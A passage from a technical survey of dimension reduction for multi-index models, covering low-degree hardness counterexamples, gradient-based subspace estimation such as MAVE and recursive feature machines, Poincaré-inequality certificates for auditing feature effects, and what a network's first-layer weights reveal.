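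The low-degree conjecture fails even for noisy problems. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved a version that also made predictions about running times longer than polynomial. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then disproved the standard version. Mao constructs random graphs in which any small set of edges is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials can't distinguish them from truly random graphs. The rank of a matrix computed from part of the graph can, in time proportional to the size of the graph. This test still works after coin flips replace a small fixed share of the edges, and the construction has a Gaussian version. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives another noisy problem, closely related to parity, that an efficient algorithm solves even though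 low-degree predictions suggest it takes exponential time. That problem, however, lacks the symmetry the conjecture requires.

These counterexamples use specially designed algebraic structure, and none is a method for recovering the subspace of a general multi-index model. Buhai and colleagues think the failure of low-degree polynomials may still be evidence of hardness, and Mao suggests a correct conjecture needs an additional condition. So p^(k/2) is a proven limit for a broad class of methods and a plausible one for efficient methods in general. An auditor who runs methods from this class on a smaller sample should expect to find nothing, whether or not the model has a dependence of order k. An auditor who can choose the inputs can avoid the limit, because it applies to random samples.

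### Noise can create a gap at exponent 2

When the response is a noisy label, an exponent of 2 doesn't always mean that the direction is easy to find. Defilippis and colleagues study even links with r = 1 and noise much larger than the signal. They define the noise sensitivity exponent β as the lowest power of the link g for which

E[g(t)^β · (t² − 1)] ≠ 0.

For t², second moments reveal the dependence without transforming the response (power 1). For the Hermite polynomial H₄, they reveal nothing until the response is squared (power 2), which makes a weak signal much weaker relative to the noise.

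If the signal's variance is a fraction q of the noise's, exhaustive search needs on the order of p/q samples. The best version of approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that is optimal among a broad class of fast methods, needs on the order of p/q^β. For H₄, β = 2, so with q = 0.01 and p = 10,000, exhaustive search needs on the order of 10⁶ samples and approximate message passing needs on the order of 10⁸.

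### Other input distributions

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) extends the theory from Gaussian inputs, which are rare in practice, to every spherically symmetric distribution. It also analyzes the number of samples and the running time separately. For a parity of r directions, one algorithm is nearly optimal in both, using on the order of p^(r/2) samples and about p^r steps (times √p if r is odd).

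In other models, using fewer samples conflicts with running faster. In one of the paper's examples, the response usually follows a parity of eight directions but, with probability p^(−3/2), follows a parity of four, two of which are shared with the eight. Starting with the larger parity takes order p⁴ samples and about p⁸ steps, while starting with the smaller one takes p⁵ samples and about p⁷ steps. The paper's lower bounds suggest that no algorithm can achieve both the smaller sample size and the shorter running time, but like other bounds of this kind, they depend on conjectures.

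Input vectors are commonly rescaled to length one. For a single-index model with k = 4, this keeps the sample size on the order of p² but raises the running time from about p³ to about p⁴.

### Models that depend only approximately on a few directions

The theorems so far assume that the response depends on exactly r combinations. A trained model might depend on a few combinations for 99 percent of inputs and behave differently on the rest. Robust learning covers this case by treating the exceptions as labels corrupted by an adversary.

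In *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) study classifiers with Gaussian inputs. They replace the generative exponent with m, the lowest degree at which moments still reveal every important direction after an adversary has changed a small share of the labels. Their algorithm also finds directions in steps. It needs order pᵐ samples, times a factor that doesn't depend on p but can be exponential in the other parameters. They prove that statistical query algorithms can't do much better than some fixed power of pᵐ. For intersections of half-spaces and for classifiers that choose the class with the highest linear score, m is at most 2.

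Approximate answers can require far less data than nearly exact ones. For a linear classifier with K classes and random label noise, statistical query algorithms need a number of samples that grows at least as p to a power proportional to K to get close to the lowest possible error. Getting within a constant factor of that error takes only a fixed power of p.

*Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) replaces the Gaussian assumption with log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of the density is concave. Gaussian and exponential distributions are log-concave, as are uniform distributions on convex regions. For any function of a fixed number of half-spaces and any c > 0, the paper's algorithm returns a predictor whose error is at most ε more than (1 + c) times the lowest possible error. The number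 of samples is polynomial in p/ε. The running time is polynomial in p but grows somewhat faster than any power of 1/ε.

This bounds the prediction error, not the subspace distance, so the predictor may leave out a direction that rarely affects the output. A bound on prediction error is still enough to certify how often a feature matters. Suppose an auditor trains a predictor without x₃, and it disagrees with the model on at most a fraction ε of inputs. If the auditor redraws x₃ from its distribution given the other features, the prediction stays the same. The model's output can therefore change only if the model and predictor disagree before or after the redraw, which happens with probability at most 2ε.

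The auditor can check ε on fresh samples without assuming anything about the link or the shape of the input distribution. If the predictor and the model agree on all of 3,000 fresh samples, then with 95 percent confidence ε is below 0.1 percent, and redrawing x₃ changes the output less than 0.2 percent of the time. The auditor needs the learning theorem only to ensure that an efficient algorithm can find such a predictor when one exists. But like any test that redraws a feature while preserving its correlations with the others, this one can miss a feature that nearly duplicates another.

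## Estimating the subspace from gradients

Gradient methods use how the response changes as the inputs move, whereas inverse regression uses how the inputs vary with the response. Gradient methods need no linearity condition, and they can recover directions even when the mean and variance of the inputs along them do not vary with the response. An auditor can compute the gradients of a trained model exactly, but with only a fixed sample the gradients have to be estimated, which in high dimension can take more data than is available.

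### Why the gradients span the whole subspace

Let f(x) = g(Bᵀx) be the average response at input x. By the chain rule, every gradient B∇g(Bᵀx) lies in the central mean subspace. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines the gradients into a p × p matrix:

M = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ] = B E[∇g(Bᵀx) ∇g(Bᵀx)ᵀ] Bᵀ.

For f = (x₁ + x₂)² with three independent standard Gaussian inputs, M has 8 in the four entries for x₁ and x₂ and zeros elsewhere. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 16, with eigenvector (1, 1, 0).

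For any unit vector v,

vᵀMv = E[(v · ∇f(x))²],

which is the mean squared slope of f in the direction v. Bruna and Hsu use this to show that for a smooth function on a convex support, the range of M is the entire central mean subspace. Suppose the range left out some direction w of the subspace. Then f would be flat along w. Take two inputs with the same projection onto the rest of the subspace. The segment between them runs only along w and directions outside the subspace, and f is flat along all of these, so f is equal at both ends. The subspace without w would then be sufficient, but the central mean subspace is by definition the smallest sufficient one.

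The argument works only if the segment stays inside the support. Suppose the support consists of two separate discs, and the output is 1 on one disc and −1 on the other. Then every gradient is zero, so M is zero, even though the output varies.

Averaging squared slopes avoids the cancellation between positive and negative contributions that can make moment methods miss directions. The table gives three averages for functions of one standard Gaussian input. Linear regression uses the average in the second column, and principal Hessian directions use the one in the third.

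| Function y | Average of y·x₁ | Average of y·(x₁² − 1) | Mean squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| x₁³ − 3x₁ | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| x₁² exp(−x₁²) | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| sign(x₁) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The third function has a generative exponent of 4, so SIR, SAVE and directional regression all fail on it. But a single exact gradient at almost any input reveals its direction. This doesn't help when only random inputs and responses are available, because low-degree methods are still subject to the order-p² limit. The last function is flat except for a jump, so M contains no information about its direction.

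Curved relationships between inputs don't cause errors in the gradient method either. When x₂ depended on x₁² and the model was f = x₁, the SIR matrix was diag(1, 0.36), which wrongly indicated that f depends on x₂. The gradient of f is (1, 0) at every input, so M = diag(1, 0).

### Fitting planes to nearby samples

To estimate the gradient at a point x from a sample, one can fit a plane to the nearby data by choosing the number a and the vector b that minimize

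Σᵢ K(‖xᵢ − x‖/h) · (yᵢ − a − bᵀ(xᵢ − x))².

The weight K falls with distance, and the bandwidth h sets the size of the window. The fitted b estimates the gradient. The outer product of gradients method fits b at every sample point, averages the matrices bbᵀ and takes the r leading eigenvectors of the average. As Yin and Li (2011) point out in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on an Ensemble of Minimum Average Variance Estimators*, the method needs only least squares and an eigendecomposition, so it can't get stuck in a local optimum.

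In high dimension, however, almost no samples are nearby. With two standard Gaussian inputs, 39 percent of samples fall within distance 1 of the center, where the data are densest. The share falls to 0.017 percent with ten inputs and to less than two in ten billion with twenty. Fitting a plane in p inputs takes at least p + 1 points, so a window of this size requires about 64,000 samples for p = 10 and more than 100 billion for p = 20.

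A wider window contains more points but averages the gradient over a larger region. The usual compromise, which Yin and Li adopt, is a window width, or bandwidth, proportional to n^(−1/(p+4)). Halving the bandwidth then requires 2^(p+4) times as many samples, which is about 16,000 times as many for p = 10.

### Minimum average variance estimation

The outer product method estimates each gradient separately, although all of them lie in the same r-dimensional subspace. Minimum average variance estimation (MAVE), which Yingcun Xia and colleagues introduced in 2002, imposes this from the start. It minimizes

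Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · (yᵢ − aⱼ − bⱼᵀBᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ))²

over the matrix B, the numbers aⱼ and the vectors bⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of sample i in the window around sample j. Each bⱼ now has only r entries. The sum measures how much the response still varies around the local fits, which explains the name.

Minimizing over everything at once is hard, but there are two easy steps to alternate between:

1. Hold B fixed and solve for aⱼ and bⱼ. This is a separate least-squares problem with r + 1 unknowns for each sample point.
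2. Hold all the aⱼ and bⱼ fixed and solve for B, which is one least-squares problem with pr unknowns.

Yin and Li start from the outer product estimate and stop when the projection matrix of B changes by less than about 10⁻⁶.

This reduces the number of unknowns, but the window is still a ball in p dimensions. Refined MAVE also changes the window. If f is flat along a direction, samples far away in that direction are as informative about the gradient as samples close by. So once the method has a rough estimate of B, it measures distance only along the estimated directions, by ‖Bᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖, and re-estimates B with the new weights. With p = 10, r = 2 and 10,000 samples, the window around the center contains about 2 samples when distance covers all ten inputs, and about 3,900 when it covers only the two relevant directions.

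The bandwidth starts at order n^(−1/(p+4)) and narrows in stages to n^(−1/(r+4)). At the final bandwidth, halving the window for r = 2 takes 64 times as many samples, whatever the value of p. Yin and Li give the resulting error as being of order

h⁴ + log n/(nhʳ) + 1/√n.

For r up to 3, the last term dominates, and refined MAVE converges as fast as SIR. For r = 8, the error shrinks only like n^(−1/3), ignoring the logarithm. Bruna and Hsu describe an earlier method based on the same idea, which stretches the window along directions that appear irrelevant in a pilot estimate. They likewise report that the convergence rate then depends exponentially on r instead of p.

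These rates hold for fixed p as n grows, and they depend on a first estimate accurate enough for later steps to improve, which comes from fits in the p-dimensional window. For p = 20 and a realistic sample size, that window has to be so wide that the fits are close to one global linear regression, whose slopes can vanish by the same cancellation as before.

If the input distribution is known, there is a way to avoid small windows. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* uses Stein's lemma, by which a Gaussian z with mean θ and variance h² in every direction satisfies

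E[∇f(z)] = E[f(z)(z − θ)]/h².

The right-hand side contains no derivative, so one can estimate it by reweighting the sample to resemble draws of z. The paper proves that the resulting outer product matrix spans the whole central mean subspace and that the error shrinks like 1/√n for every r. For a polynomial link and Gaussian inputs, the constant multiplying this rate is proportional to p raised to the polynomial's degree, and the sample size needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of that constant. With p = 100 and a cubic link, the constant includes a factor of 10⁶.

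### From the average response to the whole distribution

The methods so far all target the central mean subspace, so they can miss directions that affect the response without changing its average. In y = (x₁ + x₂)² + x₃ε, they miss x₃, which affects the average of y² but not the average of y. To find such directions, Yin and Li apply many functions to the response and run MAVE on all the transformed responses together to estimate a single B.

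The family of functions must be rich enough to determine the entire distribution of y given x. Fertl and Bura (2021) explain in *Ensemble Conditional Variance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* that indicator functions are rich enough because the average, given x, of the function that equals 1 when y ≤ t and 0 otherwise is the probability that y ≤ t, and these probabilities for all t determine the distribution. Yin and Li mostly use sin(ty) and cos(ty) with randomly drawn t. These functions are bounded, so they are less sensitive to outliers.

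Finitely many functions are enough to recover the central subspace. Each function contributes a subspace of it, and as long as the span of these contributions is smaller than the central subspace, the distance between the two is at least 1. The span therefore can't get arbitrarily close to the central subspace without equaling it. Yin and Li prove that, with probability one, the contributions from a long enough random sequence of functions span the central subspace, and that the ensemble version of refined MAVE converges at the same rate as the original. The theorem does not give the number of functions a given problem needs, although accuracy in one of their simulations was very stable as the number varied.

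Fertl and Bura look for the directions along which the transformed responses vary least, then take the orthogonal complement as their estimate of the subspace. Their estimator outperformed a MAVE ensemble in several simulations. Like gradient methods, it assumes a convex support and smooth averages.

An auditor of a noise-free model doesn't need an ensemble, because its central subspace and central mean subspace coincide.

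### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced a machine-learning algorithm that also alternates between estimating gradients and rescaling distances. Their recursive feature machine uses a kernel predictor, which has the form f̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), where K measures the similarity of two inputs. The algorithm has four steps:

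1. Set the matrix M to the identity.
2. Fit the predictor to the data, measuring similarity after multiplying every input by M^(1/2).
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor over the training inputs.
4. Replace M with this matrix and return to step 2.

The steeper the predictor is in a direction, the more that direction counts in the next round. The algorithm achieved the best results of its time on two benchmarks of tabular data with over 150 datasets. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have more recently used the algorithm to monitor and steer AI models.

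Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that a predictor's gradients can be informative well before its predictions are accurate. This matters at the start of the loop, because the first predictor treats all directions alike and usually predicts poorly in high dimension. Without this result, there would be no obvious reason to trust its gradients, and the loop could go wrong from the first step.

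Zhu and colleagues' theorem, from May 2026, concerns kernel ridge regression, which chooses the weights αᵢ by least squares with a penalty on large values. The inputs are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The response is a polynomial of r linear combinations plus Gaussian noise, with r and the degree fixed as p grows. The similarity between two inputs is a smooth function of their inner product. If n = p^(k+a) for a whole number k and some a between 0 and 1, the predictor learns little more than the part of the polynomial of degree at most k, and the predictor's AGOP approaches the AGOP of that part. If that part varies in all r directions, the span of the r leading eigenvectors of the predictor's AGOP converges to the right subspace.

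For a cubic in p = 100 inputs that depends on one direction and has a linear term, about 100^1.5 = 1,000 samples can be enough to find the direction when k = 1 and a = ½. Accurate prediction by the same method takes on the order of p³, or a million, samples, because a general cubic in 100 such inputs has about 167,000 coefficients and the method doesn't use the fact that they all derive from one direction. Once the direction is known, the remaining task is to fit a curve in one variable.

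The restriction to one direction matters because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so degree-one terms can provide only one direction, however many features they contain. When r = 2, the degree-two terms must contribute, and with a = ½ the sample size grows to 100^2.5 = 100,000.

Neither figure is the lowest known. For Gaussian inputs, order p samples can be enough in both cases, using linear regression in the first and principal Hessian directions in the second. The theorem is interesting because an ordinary predictor, fitted without regard to dimension reduction, contains the same information.

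One of the theorem's two serious limits for an auditor is that it requires low coherence, meaning that no single feature has too large a share of the subspace. Coherence is p/r times the largest diagonal entry of the projection matrix P. It equals 1 when all features contribute equally and p/r when the subspace contains one feature's own axis. The theorem requires coherence to grow more slowly than p^(1/2 + a/4), which excludes a shortcut that consists of a single feature. Some condition like this is unavoidable when inputs are ±1, because x₁² is always 1. A link t² applied to x₁ alone therefore gives a constant, while the square of an evenly weighted combination of many inputs varies.

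The bound on the subspace distance also gives no useful guarantee for a hundred inputs. With a = ½, the main error terms shrink slightly faster or slower than p^(−1/4), which is 0.32 for p = 100. The bound then multiplies the error by 4 and divides it by the smallest relevant eigenvalue. The evidence at that size comes from experiments.

Zhu and colleagues ran these experiments with p = 100, Gaussian and Laplace kernels, and two links. The first was H₁ + H₄/√24 in a single direction, where H₁ and H₄ are Hermite polynomials, and the second was z₁z₂ + ½(z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1) in two directions. As the sample grew, the angle between the estimated and true subspaces became small while the test error was still large. The theory clearly predicts this for the first link because the linear and quartic parts each have variance 1, so a predictor that has learned only the linear part leaves half the variance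 unexplained. Further rounds of the recursive feature machine substantially reduced both the angle and the test error. The experiments also included Gaussian inputs and directions that each involved only about four features, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery works under broader conditions than they can prove.

They also prove that the first update stretches every relevant direction and leaves the others essentially unchanged, provided one adds a small multiple of the identity to the AGOP so that directions with small gradients don't vanish. How much this improves the second fit is still a conjecture.

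For linear predictors, Cheng and colleagues prove a result that covers every round, assuming the response has many components and depends linearly on r combinations of the inputs. With unlimited data, the first update identifies the subspace exactly, and later updates only change the weights of directions. With n samples, the matrix stays within order √(p/n) of its ideal value in every round, even though each round reuses the same data. The proof requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and light tails. It doesn't cover nonlinear links, where the first fit may miss a direction.

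### Computing the gradients of a trained model

These difficulties all concern gradients estimated from responses. An auditor with a model's weights can compute the exact gradient at any input by backpropagation, which takes computation comparable to running the model. With only query access, the auditor can approximate the slope along one direction by evaluating the model at two nearby inputs, so checking one feature at 10,000 inputs takes 20,000 queries.

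Engineers have long done this with simulation codes. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) averages gradient outer products over random inputs and calls the span of the leading eigenvectors the active subspace. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector, so the AGOP, unlike the central subspace, also measures how strongly the model depends on each direction. For x₁ + 0.001 sin x₃ with independent standard Gaussian inputs, the nonzero eigenvalues are about 1 and 0.0000002.

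Exact gradients can also distinguish inputs that are highly correlated in the data. If x₁ and x₂ have correlation 0.99 and the model is f = x₂, every gradient is (0, 1). But each component of a gradient measures how the output changes when one input changes alone, even if that is impossible in practice. Adding 1,000 × (living area − above-ground area − basement area) to the house-price model changes no real house's predicted price, because the term is zero for every real house, but it adds (1,000, −1,000, −1,000) to every gradient.

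### From slopes to a bound on the output

A small mean squared slope limits how much the output varies. The link between them is the Poincaré inequality. For a smooth function g of one standard Gaussian variable t,

Var g(t) ≤ E[g′(t)²].

The Hermite expansion g = Σ cₖHₖ gives a short proof that the variance of g is at most its mean squared slope. The variance is the sum of k!·cₖ² over k ≥ 1. Since the derivative of Hₖ is kHₖ₋₁, the mean squared slope is the sum of k·k!·cₖ², and each term is at least as large as the matching term in the variance. The two sums are equal when g is linear, while for g = H₄ the mean squared slope is four times the variance.

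Now let x have independent standard Gaussian inputs and let v be a unit vector. Applying the inequality along v with the rest of the input held fixed, and then averaging over the rest, gives

E[Var(f(x) along v)] ≤ E[(v · ∇f(x))²].

If v is the axis of feature i, the left side is half the mean squared change in the output when we redraw that feature. The inequality is a full certificate once we have an upper bound on the right side with a stated confidence.

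Suppose the gradient never has length above 1. Then (v · ∇f)² lies between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between its sample average and its true mean. With n = 10,000 gradients and 99 percent confidence, the true mean exceeds the sample average by at most

√(ln 100/(2n)) ≈ 0.015.

If the sample average is 0.01, the output's average variance along v is at most 0.025. For comparison, a model whose gradients never exceed length 1 has a total variance of at most 1. If all 10,000 slopes are exactly zero, we can get a tighter bound. If the true mean is μ, each slope is nonzero with probability at least μ, so the probability of 10,000 zeros is at most (1 − μ)^10,000. It follows that μ is below 0.0005 with the same confidence.

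The allowance of 0.015 applies to one direction chosen in advance. Covering 10,000 features at once raises it to 0.026. An auditor who chooses the direction after looking at the gradients, for example by taking the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, needs fresh gradients to test it.

The limit on the gradient's length must hold at every input, not only at those sampled. For a neural network, the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector is a valid limit, but often a very loose one. The bound on the sampling error grows with the square of this limit, so if the proven limit is 100 instead of 1, the 0.015 becomes 150.

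Constantine and colleagues bound the error of reducing the model to its active subspace in the same way. Let F(x) be the average of f over all inputs with the same projection onto the r leading eigenvectors, and let λ₁, …, λₚ be the eigenvalues in decreasing order. Then

E[(f − F)²] ≤ C(λᵣ₊₁ + … + λₚ),

where C is 1 for standard Gaussian inputs. If the eigenvectors are off by at most ε, the right side becomes

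C(ε√(λ₁ + … + λᵣ) + √(λᵣ₊₁ + … + λₚ))².

If ε = 0.1, the leading eigenvalues sum to 1, and the rest are zero, the mean squared error is at most 0.01. This bound uses only average slopes to convert subspace error into output error, but it limits only the average output error.

The constant is different for other input distributions. It also depends on the subspace, as *A function approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces* (2025) notes, although Constantine and colleagues describe it as depending only on the domain and the density. For inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the constant is 4/π², or about 0.4, along a single feature. Along the main diagonal of a 100-dimensional cube, the line segments inside the cube can be ten times as long, and the constant can reach 40.

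Sometimes no finite constant exists. In *Generalized bounds for active subspaces*, Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2019) derive a weaker bound for independent exponential inputs in two or more dimensions, where the usual bound fails. With two inputs, if x₁ + x₂ = s, the point (x₁, x₂) is uniform on a segment of length √2·s. The constant for a segment grows with its squared length, and s has no upper limit, so no finite constant works for every s. Along a single input the constant is 4, so an auditor asking about one exponential input can still use the inequality.

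### Effects that gradients miss

The Poincaré inequality applies only to functions without jumps. The classifier sign(x₁) has zero gradient wherever the gradient exists, but its output has variance 1. Any model that returns only a decision has this problem, and so does a decision tree, because its output is constant on each of a set of boxes.

Smoothing the jump makes the inequality true again, but still not useful. Let f rise in a straight line from −1 to 1 as x₁ goes from −0.00005 to 0.00005, and be flat elsewhere. The slope on this interval is 20,000, and a Gaussian input falls in it with probability 0.00004, so all the gradients in 10,000 samples will be zero about two-thirds of the time. In that case, an auditor who used the largest observed gradient as the limit would certify that x₁ has no effect, although it determines the output almost everywhere. With the correct limit of 20,000,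 the certificate would be valid, but its bound on the variance would exceed 180,000.

The auditor could add Gaussian noise of standard deviation h to the inputs and study the averaged output, which is always smooth. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the gradient of the averaged output can be as long as 0.8/h, which is 8 when h = 0.1. The sampling error for 10,000 exact gradients of the averaged output is then 0.97, almost as large as the variance's maximum possible value of 1.

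Saturation hides effects in a similar way. Suppose a model outputs the probability 1/(1 + exp(−20x₃)), where x₃ is a yes/no feature coded as 1 or −1. Changing x₃ moves the output from almost 0 to almost 1, but the curve is nearly flat at both values, with a slope of about 0.00000004. The inequality doesn't apply because the inputs never pass through the steep region between them. If x₃ were standard Gaussian, samples near zero would raise the mean squared slope to about 1.3, well above the variance. An auditor who can see the score before the model converts it to a probability avoids the problem, because the score is 20x₃, which has a slope of 20 everywhere.

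Averages can also be accurate and still conceal a large effect. Consider

f = x₁ + 10 · max(0, x₃ − 4).

A standard Gaussian x₃ exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, so the mean squared slope along x₃ is only 0.003, compared with 1 along x₁. Yet raising x₃ from 4 to 6 adds 20 to the output. Constantine and colleagues warn that when a function varies only in a small part of its domain, sampled gradients may not reveal the true directions. Here, 10,000 gradients would miss the effect entirely 73 percent of the time. A certificate based on those zeros would put the average variance along x₃ below 0.05. That would be correct, because the inequality limits the variance averaged over all inputs and not the change at any one of them. (Bounding how often large changes occur is a different problem.)

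## What a trained network's weights reveal

Sampled gradients can't rule out an effect in a region that no sample reaches, but a network's weights sometimes can. Suppose the network begins by computing Wx, where W is a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input, and every later step uses only Wx. The network then has the form f(x) = h(Wx). If Wv = 0 for some direction v, then

f(x + v) = h(Wx + Wv) = h(Wx) = f(x)

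at every input x. The directions that W maps to zero form its null space, and the network ignores all of them. This null-space guarantee needs no assumption about the input distribution, the later layers or the training. It does require W to be the only route into the network, so a connection that carries the raw input past the first layer would break it.

If W has fewer rows than columns, it has a null space. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the size of this space for image classifiers that cut each picture into patches and pass every patch through the same linear map. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels in three colors contains 3,072 numbers. One base-size model maps them to 768, so a 2,304-dimensional space of changes to each patch has no effect on its output. With 16 × 16 patches, the base-size model had a null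 space of only 2 dimensions, and the large model had none.

These null spaces consist of patterns across many pixels. For a single pixel to have no effect on the network's output, whatever the values of the others, its column in W must be zero. A model can therefore be insensitive to three-quarters of the dimensions of a patch and still respond to every pixel in it.

### Directions that later layers cancel

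The converse of the guarantee is false. Consider a network with two neurons,

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) + max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1).

The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so W maps no direction to zero. But when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, both neurons are active and the output is 2x₁ + 2. The second layer cancels x₂, even though the weights on x₂ are as large as those on x₁. Outside this range, the output can depend on x₂. For example, the input (0, 0) gives 2, while (0, 5) gives 6. If the second neuron were a copy of the first and the output subtracted one from the other, they would cancel for every input.

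The central subspace lies in the span of the rows of the first-layer weight matrix W, but may be much smaller. The sizes of the weights don't determine it either, because dividing all first-layer weights and biases of a ReLU network by 1,000 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that data can't identify W when the later layers are unknown, and instead estimates the relevant inputs from second moments, much as principal Hessian directions does.

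Analyzing the later layers as well would settle the question in principle, but it can take too long. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that for networks with binary inputs, deciding whether flipping a given feature always changes the prediction is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. Deciding whether a flip ever changes the prediction is also hard, because a network can compute "x₁ is true and φ is true", where φ is any logical formula in the other inputs. Such a network depends on x₁ only if some combination of inputs makes φ true, and deciding whether one exists is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

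### Why W usually has full rank

Training normally starts from random weights. If there are at least as many neurons as input dimensions, a random W has no null space, and training rarely creates one. For each sample, the gradient with respect to W is a column of error signals times the transposed input xᵀ, so plain gradient descent changes the rows of W only within the span of the training inputs. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) uses this to estimate the subspace containing the training data from the difference between final and initial weights.

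Training leaves the random starting weights unchanged in directions outside the span of the training inputs. For example, if one pixel is black, coded as 0, in every training image, its weights never change from their random starting values. If that pixel is nonzero in an image after deployment, the output will generally change, although nothing in the training data supports that dependence.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, reduces these leftovers without removing them. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step multiplies them by 0.99999, so 37 percent remains after 100,000 steps.

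In *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022) study labels that depend on r combinations of p-dimensional Gaussian inputs. They train the first-layer weights W of a two-layer network with weight decay, using a fresh sample at each step. If the decay is strong enough, the average update shrinks the part of W outside the relevant subspace. After on the order of p/ε² steps, the typical row of W is within ε of the subspace. For p = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 10 million steps, times a constant, and W is still only approximately low-rank. *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery* (2025) extends the result and finds that training the first-layer biases is also essential.

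In *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023), deep ReLU networks trained on labels that depend on a single direction showed no significant drop in the singular values of their average gradient outer product (AGOP), but adding purely linear layers to a shallow network sharpened the drop. The paper also distinguishes low rank in a deep network's weights from dependence on few directions.

### Building the low rank into the network

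Xu and Yu (2025), in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, force the first layer to have rank r. It computes Bᵀx, where B is a p × r matrix with orthonormal columns, and passes only these r numbers on. The network therefore ignores at least p − r dimensions of the input, however badly it is trained. Their theorem concerns whether the columns of B also span the central mean subspace of the labels.

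Xu and Yu prove that the network with the smallest squared error on the sample is consistent if its depth grows at a suitable rate with n. Their proof assumes that r is known, the inputs are bounded, the response has light tails, and the link is Hölder continuous, which limits how fast it can change. It doesn't need a linearity condition. It also assumes sharpness, which means that any B more than δ from the truth leaves at least some variance M(δ) > 0 of the average response unexplained. A large enough network with the right B can fit the average response as closely as desired, so the best network has the right B.

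The consistency result gives no rate for the subspace distance, but its proof bounds the excess prediction error by a constant times n^(−1/3)(log n)³ for r = 2 and the smoothest links covered. At a million samples this bound is 26 times the constant, too large to be useful for outputs of ordinary size, though Xu and Yu say the rate may not be optimal. Converting it into a bound on the subspace distance would also require M(δ), which depends on the unknown link and is tiny for functions such as x₁ + 0.001 sin x₃.

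The theorem also applies to the exact minimizer of the training error, which gradient descent may not find. *Golden Ratio-Based Sufficient Dimension Reduction* likewise proves its result for the best network on a finite grid of weights, but its algorithm trains several networks and keeps the one with the smallest validation error, which may not be the network the proof covers.

In simulations, the method did well on complicated links. The table gives average errors over 100 runs, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries of P − P̂.

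| Response | p | r | n | Network | MAVE | SAVE | SIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁⁴ plus noise | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.135 | 0.160 | 0.315 | 0.897 |
| log(x₁ + x₁x₂) plus strong noise | 10 | 2 | 200 | 1.197 | 1.187 | 0.367 | 0.830 |
| Three directions, one with a jump | 6 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.075 | 0.924 | 1.678 | 1.652 |
| Sum of eight curved terms | 10 | 8 | 2,000 | 0.140 | 0.360 | 0.364 | 1.410 |

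For x₁⁴ with 30 inputs and 200 samples, the network's average error was 0.276 with a standard deviation of 0.274, compared with 0.214 and 0.051 for MAVE. The network's wide spread suggests that some training runs ended far from the best solution.

When r is unknown, Xu and Yu let B be p × p and show that the column space of the best B still contains the true subspace. Every full-rank B has this property because its columns span the whole input space, so the result alone does not rule out any input direction. On weather records from Seoul with 21 predictors, cross-validation chose 19.6 dimensions on average. The test error was 0.602, compared with 0.774 for an ordinary network, but the null-space guarantee covers only one or two combinations of predictors.

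### What gradient descent provably finds

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, analyze the training itself. Their network has two layers and an activation function that is roughly quadratic near zero. The inputs are Gaussian, and the noise-free response is a polynomial of fixed degree in r combinations of them. Training has two stages:

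1. Start from tiny random weights and update only the first layer, for T steps, on one half of the data.
2. Draw new random biases and fit only the output weights on the other half.

In the first stage the outputs stay near zero, and weight decay is just strong enough to erase the old weights at each step. Each neuron's weight vector w therefore becomes approximately a multiple of Σ̂w, where

Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(0, yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

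and ℓ′(0, y) is the slope of the loss at a prediction of zero. For squared loss this slope is proportional to −y, so if y averages zero, Σ̂ estimates a multiple of the matrix that principal Hessian directions uses. Repeated multiplication by a matrix is a standard way to find its leading eigenvectors, and gradient descent here approximately carries it out.

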